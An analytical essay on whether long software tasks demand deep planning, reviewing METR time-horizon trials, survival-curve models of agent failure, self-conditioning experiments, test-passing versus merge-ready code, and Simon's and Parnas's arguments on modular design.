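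Reading can be a form of lookahead, as when a developer who is about to change a function opens every file that uses it to see what would break. It can also involve no planning, as when someone reads a manual to find the name of a command. An activity log records both as a person with a file open, so the 58% of time spent on comprehension is not a measure of shallow work. The share spent on editing isn't either, because people can think while they type.

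### METR's recordings of open-source developers

Human observers can distinguish more activities than an automatic log can. METR's largest set of activity labels comes from a randomised trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 issues, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each issue, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI tools, and METR paid $150 an hour either way.

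Developers recorded their screens, and METR paid people with programming experience to label 128 recordings, totalling 143 hours. Labellers marked each stretch to within about ten seconds, using 27 categories such as reading the issue, reading code, writing code, writing tests, running tests, waiting for code to compile and messaging colleagues. Becker and colleagues then removed recordings with broken video or cheating, and those whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. This left 74 recordings, totalling 84 hours.

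The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for or reading information. Instead, they spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI (about 4% of the time) and reviewing or correcting its output (about 9%). Their screens were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time.

The developers had defined their issues before the coin flips, so the two groups of issues should have been equally deep on average. The tools still increased human completion time by a fifth. This slowdown was measured in early 2025, when developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the effect may well be different with current models. A speedup would also show that completion time can change while depth stays the same.

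Current AI tools have made such measurements harder. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 and concluded that its data were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reports that METR also distrusted the recorded times of developers who ran several AI agents at once. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour, it is unclear how much of that hour each task took.

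### Where planning could escape the record

The trial's closest label to planning is "thinking", which covers a developer who is still at the computer and appears to be considering what to do next. Labellers had to judge this from a screen on which little was happening, so a developer comparing two designs would look much the same as one thinking about something unrelated. They also had to label mixed activity by whatever took up most of the time. A stretch counted as writing code if more than half of it was writing, and reading got its own label only if it lasted about 30 seconds. A developer who paused for 20 seconds in the middle of a function and decided how the rest of the program should call it would probably be labelled as writing code.

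Depth depends on what a person compares, not on how long the comparison takes, so even a perfect record of thinking time would not measure it. In the job where an engineer chooses a data format and then builds everything on it, the choice takes at most half an hour, or about 6% of the day. If the engineer decides in five minutes, or 1% of the day, those minutes would still contain nearly all the depth in the job, and most of the remaining time could be spent reading, typing and testing. A breakdown showing that people spend little time on design may therefore mean either that long tasks involve little planning or that a few short decisions determine how well the rest of the day goes.

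Experience makes these decisions even harder to see. One developer in the trial said that AI did not change how he approached an issue, because he already knew how the change should be made and "the scope is not variable". An expert like this may compare no alternatives during the recording, because years of work have taught him which options turn out well. The recording shows that a person with his knowledge can do the job without visible search, but not how he acquired that knowledge.

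Some planning also takes place before the recording starts. Becker and colleagues asked developers to choose issues that would take no more than two hours, or to divide longer ones. A developer who divides a large job has to decide where each part begins and ends, and a poor division can cause trouble in every part. We would expect much of the planning in a large project to happen at this stage, but the time limits and recordings apply only to the resulting pieces. METR's benchmark has a similar gap, because someone turns each task into a well-defined problem before the timing starts. METR also points out that its tasks are all self-contained, while most jobs that take months require people to work together. The recordings therefore leave out most of the time that people spend agreeing on a plan.

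Selection probably removed more of the deep tasks, in which an early mistake could spoil a week of work, because three choices favoured small, clear jobs. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the trial reported submitting neatly packaged tasks and holding back large open-ended ones, which were harder to describe in a form the study could use. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 issues during the trial, 11 of them because they proved too hard to implement. Becker and colleagues labelled the shorter recordings first to get through as many as possible.

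The evidence that completion time can vary independently of decision depth is stronger than the evidence that long tasks are shallow. People who repaired the same code took between five minutes and an hour and a half, depending on what they already knew. Scrambled file names doubled the time for a simple search, and access to AI tools changed the time for ordinary issues by a fifth. None of these differences depended on the problem being deeper. But no recording can show what would have happened if the person had chosen differently at a given moment, and that determines whether looking further ahead would have helped.

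## What success rates and failed runs show about depth

If a long task is a chain of shallow steps, and any slip ends the attempt, an agent's success rate should fall with task length in a particular way. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked for this pattern in the data of Kwa and colleagues. He used the simplest model in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The model assumes a constant hazard rate: an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human completion time. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so the agent's 50% time horizon, T₅₀, acts as a half-life:

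$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

S(t) is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person t minutes. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

A chain of independent steps produces this curve. If a task that takes a human t minutes has n steps per minute, and the agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^(nt). The half-life is then ln 2/(−n ln p). Ord found that the constant-rate curve fitted the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one free parameter instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

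Even a perfect fit would not show that the steps are shallow, because the model does not represent why a step fails. For example, a project might present one difficult design choice per hour, each of which an agent can judge only by tracing the consequences through dozens of later steps. An agent that gets half of these choices right and makes no other errors has a half-life of one hour. At whole numbers of hours, its success rates would match those of an agent with the same half-life that fails only because of random typing errors, even though the first agent fails only because it lacks lookahead.

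### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

The constant-rate model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed more often. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322$$

so the 80% horizon should be about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. He considered this close enough, given the noise.

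Across all their models, Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. The average slope of METR's fitted curves, about 0.6 per doubling of task length, gives a ratio in the same range. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by four, which takes ln 4/0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of task length, making the task about five times shorter. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than it would with a single half-life, and there are more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones.

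The gap may be wider for some later models. METR's January 2026 table gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. In a reply to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a METR researcher gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what appeared to be the same model, which makes the ratio about 7.6. Both numbers are uncertain. A METR researcher wrote in a METR note (2026) that error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and were worse for Opus 4.5. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks were in the length range that mattered most for recent models, so one or two extra successes could noticeably change a horizon. METR's March 2026 correction also lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

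### Mixed tasks or a changing failure rate

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the wider gap even if the agent's failure rate never changes during a task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The agent then completes 50% of tasks that are about 55 minutes long and 80% of those that are about 10.5 minutes long, so the two lengths differ by a factor of 5.3. Among two-hour tasks, it fails nearly all the hard ones but completes 84% of the easy ones. The combined curve alone would make the agent appear to become more reliable as it worked. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

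Alternatively, the failure rate may really decline as a task goes on. An agent might fail early because it misreads the instructions, then find and repair most of its later mistakes. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows for this:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here λ sets the time scale, and κ determines whether the failure rate stays constant during the task (κ equal to 1), falls (κ below 1) or rises (κ above 1). Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. When κ is between 0.6 and 0.9, the 80% horizon is 3.5 to 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which covers METR's range. Hamilton suggested that people who understand a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fail later, while models keep making random errors. But the new curve fitted no better than METR's, since each was the better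 fit for seven models. Hamilton also warned that task time and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data.

Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because of these results. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose wide gap suggested a much lower κ than Hamilton had estimated.

The change of mind may have been premature. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can reproduce the curve exactly. Suitable mixtures of tasks in which the failure rate rises can also reproduce it. In one simulation, every task had a constant failure rate but difficulty varied between tasks, and Hamilton's formula still gave a κ of 0.53. A κ below 1 is therefore no evidence that agents recover from their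 mistakes.

Tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 either succeeded in every run or failed in every run on about two thirds of the tasks that take people roughly two hours. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task, and if each run had an even chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's larger suite were unanimous. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and METR's curve gave the correct probabilities of success.

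Small random slips therefore cannot fully explain failure. Something about particular tasks stops a given model nearly every time. The cause could be a choice that requires more lookahead than the model has, but it could just as well be missing knowledge, an unfamiliar tool or a fault in the task.

Moss and a statistician who works with METR disagree about how much this variation affects the 80% horizon. Moss fitted a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty. Under this model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than a minute for tasks drawn at random. The statistician replied that a similar model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent language models. METR estimated many of the human completion times instead of measuring them, and the statistician suspected that errors in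 these times were making tasks look more varied than they are. If a task listed at one hour takes a person three hours, an agent's failure on it wrongly counts as a failure on one-hour work. Such errors flatten the curve and widen the gap without any change in the agent's behaviour.

### What repeated runs add

Running an agent twice on the same task can help distinguish differences in difficulty between tasks from a failure rate that changes during a task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the agent should pass a one-hour task twice in a row as often as it passes an equally hard two-hour task once, because the total risk is the same. If the failure rate falls during a task, the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first, so its rate of passing one-hour tasks twice should match its rate of passing some longer task, of more than two hours, once. If the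 failure rate rises, the matching task should be shorter than two hours.

Zhao applied this test separately to METR's public data for the original suite and for the larger 2026 suite. Among models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes, the median match came at about 1.3 times the original length on the original suite and 1.4 times on the 2026 suite. The main analyses gave no statistically significant evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the results pointed to a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. On the 2026 suite, this finding disappeared for tasks whose human times METR had measured.

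The test depends on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Repeated runs must be independent, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. Interpreting the result as a change during a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a two-hour task. Otherwise, the result could mean that difficulty grows faster than human time, as we would expect if longer tasks contained deeper choices. Compounding errors would produce the same pattern with no increase in depth. Zhao suggests separating these explanations by running agents repeatedly on nested portions of the same task. The analysis is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation, which the author then checked.

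### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

A more direct test is to take planning out of a task and see whether length still causes failure. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. The model got its plan from the named words and its knowledge from the dictionary, so it never had to choose between courses of action or look ahead.

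The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and required them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even when both did the first step almost perfectly.

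Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, so these failures were not independent slips at a constant rate. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct record, the largest models (over 200 billion parameters) were still almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Removing the earlier turns reduced the effect, but asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve it.

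The effect did not appear in Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Written reasoning also greatly increased how much work a model could do in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, the longest sums that models could complete with at least 80% accuracy were:

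| Model | Numbers added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Models can fail at long tasks that contain no decisions, and they can become much better at them without any improvement in planning. A decline in success with task length is therefore weak evidence that longer tasks are deeper. Written reasoning helped on the tasks without decisions, even though there was nothing to search for. On real projects, an agent might also use written reasoning to compare alternatives, so its benefits there could easily be mistaken for the benefits of search.

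But we can't tell from the experiment what share of failures on real projects come from poor execution. A coding agent would write a short script to add up the numbers, and a failed test may reveal a mistake in its code in time to fix it. Sinha and colleagues counted any error as failure, even if the model later corrected it. They did find self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks, which cover household tasks in a text-based world, general research questions and online shopping.

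### Failed runs sorted by hand

Transcripts of failed runs contain information about causes that success rates leave out. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and assigned each to one category:

| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
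| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Poor planning or tool choice accounts for 13% of GPT-4's failures and 19% of o1's. The samples are too small to show a real increase, since the 95% interval for o1 runs from about 9% to 35%. The failed tasks also differ, because o1 solved many of the easier ones and failed on harder ones. The clearest change is that o1 seldom had GPT-4's most common problem, repeating an action that had already failed. This is an improvement in responding to feedback, which does not require looking further ahead.

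The category is both too broad and too narrow to measure failures of lookahead. It includes bad plans, but also the use of the wrong command-line tool, which can be a mistake about the very next step. It also misses some planning failures. If an agent gives up because a design it chose two hours earlier has made the job unmanageable, a reader who classifies the run by how it ended would record giving up too early. Half of o1's failures were classified as giving up too early, and bad planning could have caused many of them or none.

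Both models are also old. The strongest agents of 2026 complete most of the tasks that GPT-4 failed, so the remaining failures may have a different mix of causes. Agents in 2023 and 2024 often failed for simpler reasons first, so the low share of planning failures in those years may understate how much planning matters once those simpler problems are gone.

### Many short attempts against one long effort

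RE-Bench (2024) compared agents with human experts on research problems under different total time limits. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts did slightly better, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The experts gained more from extra time, while agents did best by making many short attempts and keeping the highest score.

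The result describes agents from 2024 and may not hold for current ones. o3 later reached a 40% success rate on these problems, but that rate compares it with a single human standard, so it does not show whether agents now gain as much from additional hours as people do.

The human advantage from extra time could have come largely from memory rather than deeper planning. An agent that keeps starting afresh loses what it learned in each attempt, such as which part of a program is slow or which training setting makes a model unstable. A person who works for eight hours keeps that knowledge, which makes every later choice easier to judge. People could therefore do better with more time even if they chose each step by what looked best at the time.

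## Feedback and undo in the benchmark tasks

An agent that always takes the step that looks best at the time will sometimes choose wrong, but in software it can often find out within seconds and go back. Suppose a programmer needs a function that turns a date into text, and the language offers four. She could choose by prediction, which means reading how each function works, working out what it would return and following that result through the rest of the program. She could also choose by trial:

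1. Save the current version of the file.
2. Insert the first function and compile the program. The compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, stops with an error if the function expects a different kind of date. The message names the line.
3. If the program compiles, run a test that compares the output with the correct text.
4. If the test fails, restore the saved file and insert the next function.

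She doesn't have to work out whether the parts fit together or what the program would do when it runs, because the compiler error and the failing test show her. She can easily undo a wrong guess by restoring the file, so she doesn't need to be confident before she acts. She still compares the consequences of four actions, but she reads them in the computer's output instead of predicting them.

Undo can also replace deeper lookahead. In the data-format job, an engineer who can't predict which of the two formats will be fast enough could build on one and, if it proves too slow, restore the morning's files and start again with the other. Starting again requires no foresight, but it adds a second day, which doubles the completion time.

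### Twenty choices with four options each

Suppose a job contains 20 choices, each with four options, exactly one of them right. If the programmer can test each choice alone, she needs at most 4 × 20 = 80 trials, and about 50 on average. If she can only test the complete set, and the test reports only pass or fail, there are 4^20, or about 10^12, combinations to try. At one trial a minute, testing each choice alone takes at most 80 minutes, while trying every combination would take about two million years.

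Real choices often interact in small groups. The next table gives the largest number of trials when a test can judge only a whole group at once:

| Choices per group | Number of groups | Most trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 10 | 160 |
| 5 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 2 | about 2.1 million |
| 20 | 1 | about 1.1 trillion |

Trial and error works well when choices interact in pairs, but when they interact in groups of ten, it works only if the programmer can first rule out most of the options by reasoning.

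A test score is enough for her to find the faulty choices if she can undo her changes. Suppose the test reports how many of the 20 choices are right but not which ones. She can change one choice at a time. If the score rises, the new option is right; if it falls, the old one was; and if it stays the same, both are wrong. This takes at most 61 trials, including the first.

### What trial and error requires

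These small numbers depend on feedback that is early, accurate and specific to one choice, and on an undo that restores everything relevant.

Feedback is early if it arrives before the agent has built much on the choice. If feedback on the first choice comes only after the fifth, correcting the first may mean redoing the other four. A slow check is a problem even when it comes at the right point. Eighty one-hour trials take two working weeks, so an engineer who can rule out half the options with ten minutes of thought should do so.

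Accuracy matters because small errors add up. Suppose checks accept one in ten bad options and never reject a good one, and the agent moves on as soon as an option passes. The chance that all 20 choices are right is then only about 5%. Repeating a check helps if its errors are random, but not if it never tests the case in which the bad option fails.

Averaging out random errors can take a lot of computing, especially in machine-learning research. Suppose a change to a training script raises the final score by half a point, while scores from repeated runs of the same script have a standard deviation of one point. A researcher needs 32 runs of each version for the measured difference to be twice its standard error. If each run takes an hour, testing this one change takes 64 hours of computing, so a good guess about which changes are worth testing is valuable.

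Feedback stops being specific when something other than the agent's choice affects the result. If a web service slows down under heavy traffic, an engineer who changes a setting at a quiet hour may credit the change with the improvement.

The undo also has to cover more than files. Version control restores a program's earlier text, but it doesn't recall an email, give back a query used from a limited allowance or restore a deleted database record. Leftovers from one trial can also distort the next, as when a package installed for the first option makes the second appear to work. Researchers who add tree search to agents face the same problem when they save and restore an agent's whole environment.

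### METR's messiness labels

Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 properties that they expected to make real work harder than benchmark work, and called them "messiness" factors. Two contractors and one researcher marked each factor as present or absent, and the number present is the task's messiness score. Four of the factors bear directly on feedback and undo:

| Factor | A task has it if |
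|---|---|
| Not easily resettable | The agent would find it difficult to return everything that matters for success to its starting state. A reset counts as easy if the agent can do it without having planned for it, even by retracing its steps. Damage from obviously bad actions, such as deleting the whole environment, doesn't count. |
| Irreversible mistake availability | Someone at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the field, and new to the task, has more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the work that permanently lowers the score they can reach. |
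| Resource limited | The agent has to use something that runs out and is hard to replace, such as a fixed number of queries, and using it wisely matters more than managing the usual limits on time, tokens and cost. |
| No provided verification mechanisms | The task offers no way to check an answer or score during the run, so checking takes the agent some real work. |

Two more factors concern misleading feedback. "Difficult counterfactuals" applies when the agent can't easily tell whether its actions caused an effect. "Implicit generalizability required" applies when a result could meet every stated condition and still be useless, as with a small language model that scores well but takes a minute to produce one token.

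The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. By comparison, Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They do not report how many tasks have each factor, so we can't tell from the average how many lack a good undo. A task can score three because it comes from real life, requires the agent to gather information and includes an unusual constraint, even if every mistake in it is reversible.

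They list among the suite's limitations that very few tasks punish single mistakes. The one exception they name is submitting an answer too early on an HCAST task. They contrast the suite's tasks with chess, where one blunder can lose the game. The tasks were designed to be forgiving partly to save money, since one slip could otherwise spoil hours of paid work by the people being timed.

METR's time horizon therefore comes mostly from tasks where trial and error works unusually well. If agents can complete these tasks without much lookahead, that may be because of how METR built them rather than because all eight-hour jobs need little lookahead.

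On HCAST tasks, each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than predicted from the task's length. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation not explained by length. But the eight points are an average over all the factors, and could come largely from ones unrelated to undo. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose factors they expected to be difficult for current models, which probably exaggerates the effect. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, and there are very few short, messy ones to compare them with.

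Agents improved about equally on cleaner and messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rate on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups. However, even the messier tasks are tidy compared with writing a research paper.

Transcripts of the runs show agents trying things instead of predicting what would work. In one task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place and then made several failed repairs, which left duplicated functions and indentation errors. It then rewrote the whole file and carried on. The earlier GPT-4 Turbo got stuck on a misplaced backslash in the same task and gave up. In another task, agents typically guessed how to call an unfamiliar web service and opened the documentation only after an error. This is wasteful, but harmless as long as errors carry no penalty.

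The same habits worked badly where feedback was missing. All the models that Kwa and colleagues tested often had difficulty telling whether their solution was correct without tests or a checking script. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to guess a hidden function when each probe was costly. One of the paper's main authors later wrote for METR that some work, where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify, would need success rates of at least 98% to be worth automating.

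### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Tests are the most common form of feedback in software, so it matters how often code that passes them is good. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real open-source issues, an agent receives a description of the problem and the program as it was before the fix. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark then runs some tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and others that passed before and should still pass. To get feedback on the bug while it works, an agent generally has to write its own test.

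METR (2026) asked maintainers whether they would accept such repairs. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged into the main version, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by this figure to allow for the reviewers' inconsistency.

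Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the model-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted approval rate was 24 percentage points below the test score. The maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious. But METR had also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

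METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study, also found problems that the tests missed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from the trial of open-source developers, who had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. It passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions, four of which had passed, and judged none ready to merge. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, two had other quality problems, and one did not do the main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four.

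Few of these faults require lookahead to avoid. Anyone who checks for missing documentation can see it before submission, and a formatting tool finds formatting errors in seconds. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would receive comments and act on them. METR thinks better prompting would probably remove many of the remaining problems, and does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review. The gap is therefore mainly evidence that tests give incomplete feedback. Changes that break other parts of a program look more like failures of foresight, but tests of those parts would have caught them too.

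Agents can add the missing tests themselves, but a test helps only if it fails when the code is wrong. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, checks this by running the agent's tests on working code, then again after replacing the relevant part with a stub that does nothing. The tests must pass the first time and fail the second. Many tests in real projects would not meet a similar standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged performance fixes by coding agents and found that most came with tests that also passed on the unrepaired code. About a third of the performance tests and benchmarks used a toy workload. An agent that relied on such tests could accept a useless change.

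Human review is an imperfect standard too. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of agents' refactorings (changes meant to improve code without altering what it does). Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks for errors and poor style. Good changes can also go unmerged. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) analyzed 8,106 repairs and linked rejection or neglect to failing tests and incomplete repairs, but also to workflow and timing.

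Reviewers may also judge AI work more harshly. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents rated their willingness to accept human and AI changes that had passed all automatic checks. For refactorings, 146 gave the AI change a lower rating and 21 a higher one. The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) put more weight on independent reasoning than on tests before approving AI changes. Both surveys record what people said they would do. But such prejudice can't easily explain METR's 2026 result, because its reviewers did not know who had written each change.

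### Fixes that pass now and obstruct later work

A change can pass every current test and still make later changes harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote before, but no record of its earlier reasoning, and it never sees the tests. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files, then adds support for two more programming languages at the second stage and three more at the fifth. An agent that initially scatters Python-specific code throughout the program, instead of putting it behind a common interface, has to rewrite much of it later.

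None of the 15 models completed any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those carried over from earlier stages, at 14.8% of the stages. Models passed the core tests, which cover what the specification states or shows, at 64.6% of stages at the start of a problem but only 35.5% at the end. The code also became more tangled. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, with nearly identical branches for seven different options. Complexity became more concentrated in already complicated functions in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human projects. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark with 98 milestones in which agents build on their own earlier code, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

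These results are the clearest sign so far that locally good steps can add up to a bad outcome. But early design mistakes are only part of the explanation. The ratios that Orlanski and colleagues report imply that models passed all of a stage's new tests only about 26% of the time at the first stage, where no earlier design could interfere. At the last stage, the rate was about 7%. Most of the early failures must have another cause, probably unstated edge cases that the agents could not discover without feedback. Later stages may also be inherently harder. To isolate the effect of the design, researchers could have agents attempt the last stage twice, starting once from their own code and once from a well-designed version.

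When Orlanski and colleagues told three GPT models to write a plan before coding, the code started out less tangled but deteriorated at about the same rate, and the share of stages with every test passed fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. The agents could plan only for the current specification, so the experiment didn't test whether planning further ahead would help. Good design also doesn't always require predicting later requirements. For example, an engineer who routinely keeps language-specific code in one place will be ready to add another language.

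Restoring an earlier version of a file helps little once later stages depend on the current one, because the agent would also lose the work done in those stages. Correcting an early design choice then means rewriting the parts of the program that rely on it, and the effort depends on how much of the program that is.

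## How far modular software limits planning depth

The way designers divide a program into parts largely determines how much of it relies on any one choice. If a choice affects only the part that contains it, a programmer can make it without thinking about the rest of the program. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave the classic argument that complex systems tend to have such parts, using two watchmakers and a safe as illustrations.

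### Two watchmakers and a safe

The watchmakers Tempus and Hora both build watches of 1,000 parts and have to put down their work when the phone rings. Tempus's watch falls to pieces if he puts it down unfinished. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and joins ten of those into a watch, which makes 111 assemblies in all. If he is interrupted, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

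Suppose the phone rings with probability p = 0.01 while either man is adding a part. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of teaching notes for an MIT course on computer systems, derives the expected number of steps. Adding the kth part takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker has to assemble the previous k − 1 parts. The expected number of steps for k parts is then

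$$S_k = \frac{1 + S_{k-1}}{1-p} = \frac{(1-p)^{-k} - 1}{p}, \qquad S_0 = 0$$

Assembling ten parts takes 10.6 steps on average, so Hora needs about 1,174 steps for a watch. Tempus needs about 2.3 million, or 1,973 times as many. Simon estimated 4,000 times as many. Saltzer explains that Simon compared the work lost per interruption when he should have compared the work lost per assembly.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on the error rate. If the phone rings a tenth as often, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora 1,116, a ratio of only 1.5.

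Neither watchmaker has to choose between options, because the parts go together in a known order. The story is therefore about errors in carrying out a long plan. It explains why saving progress helps an agent that makes mistakes on 1% of its steps, but not how far ahead the agent must plan.

A safe with ten dials and 100 settings per dial has 10^20 combinations, and a blind search would try half of them on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 10 × 50 = 500 trials.

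In both safes, the right setting for one dial never depends on another. The search is short only when a click confirms each correct setting. Similarly, dividing a program into independent modules saves little search unless a programmer can check each module separately, with quick feedback such as tests and compilers provide.

### Near-decomposability

Few real systems divide as cleanly as the dials. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible compared with the interactions within them. He concludes that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run.

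His example is a well-insulated building. Insulating walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, but the rooms take days to reach the same temperature. After a few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to measure the temperature throughout the building.

A summary of what a module does serves the same purpose in software as the thermometer. A programmer writing a monthly report needs to know which records the storage module returns and how quickly, but not how it arranges them on disk. She can ignore thousands of details as long as the summary covers everything that affects her work.

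Simon points out that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, but he considers them common in nature. A commentary with the same title as his paper, *The architecture of complexity*, objects that real systems also have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon can only hope these matter less. In a program, we can measure the connections to check whether they do.

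### Hidden decisions and design rules

Programmers can also create near-decomposability deliberately. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas advised designers to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to hide each one inside its own module. Other modules may use that module only through its interface, which is the set of functions it provides and how they are specified to behave.

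Parnas compared two designs for a small program that produces an alphabetical index. The first had one module for each stage, such as reading the text and sorting the lines, and all relied on how the program stored lines in memory. A change in storage would have meant rewriting every module. The second design hid the storage method behind a few functions, so the same change would have affected only one module.

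The same rule would help in the data-format job. Suppose the storage module must return all records for a given date, oldest first, within 50 milliseconds. The engineer can try a sorted list, an index or a database, and test whether each meets that requirement. Any option that passes will work equally well for the rest of the program, so she doesn't have to trace its consequences further.

This works only if the promise covers every property the other modules rely on. If it left out speed, a slow format would pass the module's tests, and the engineer would still find the problem in the last hour of the day.

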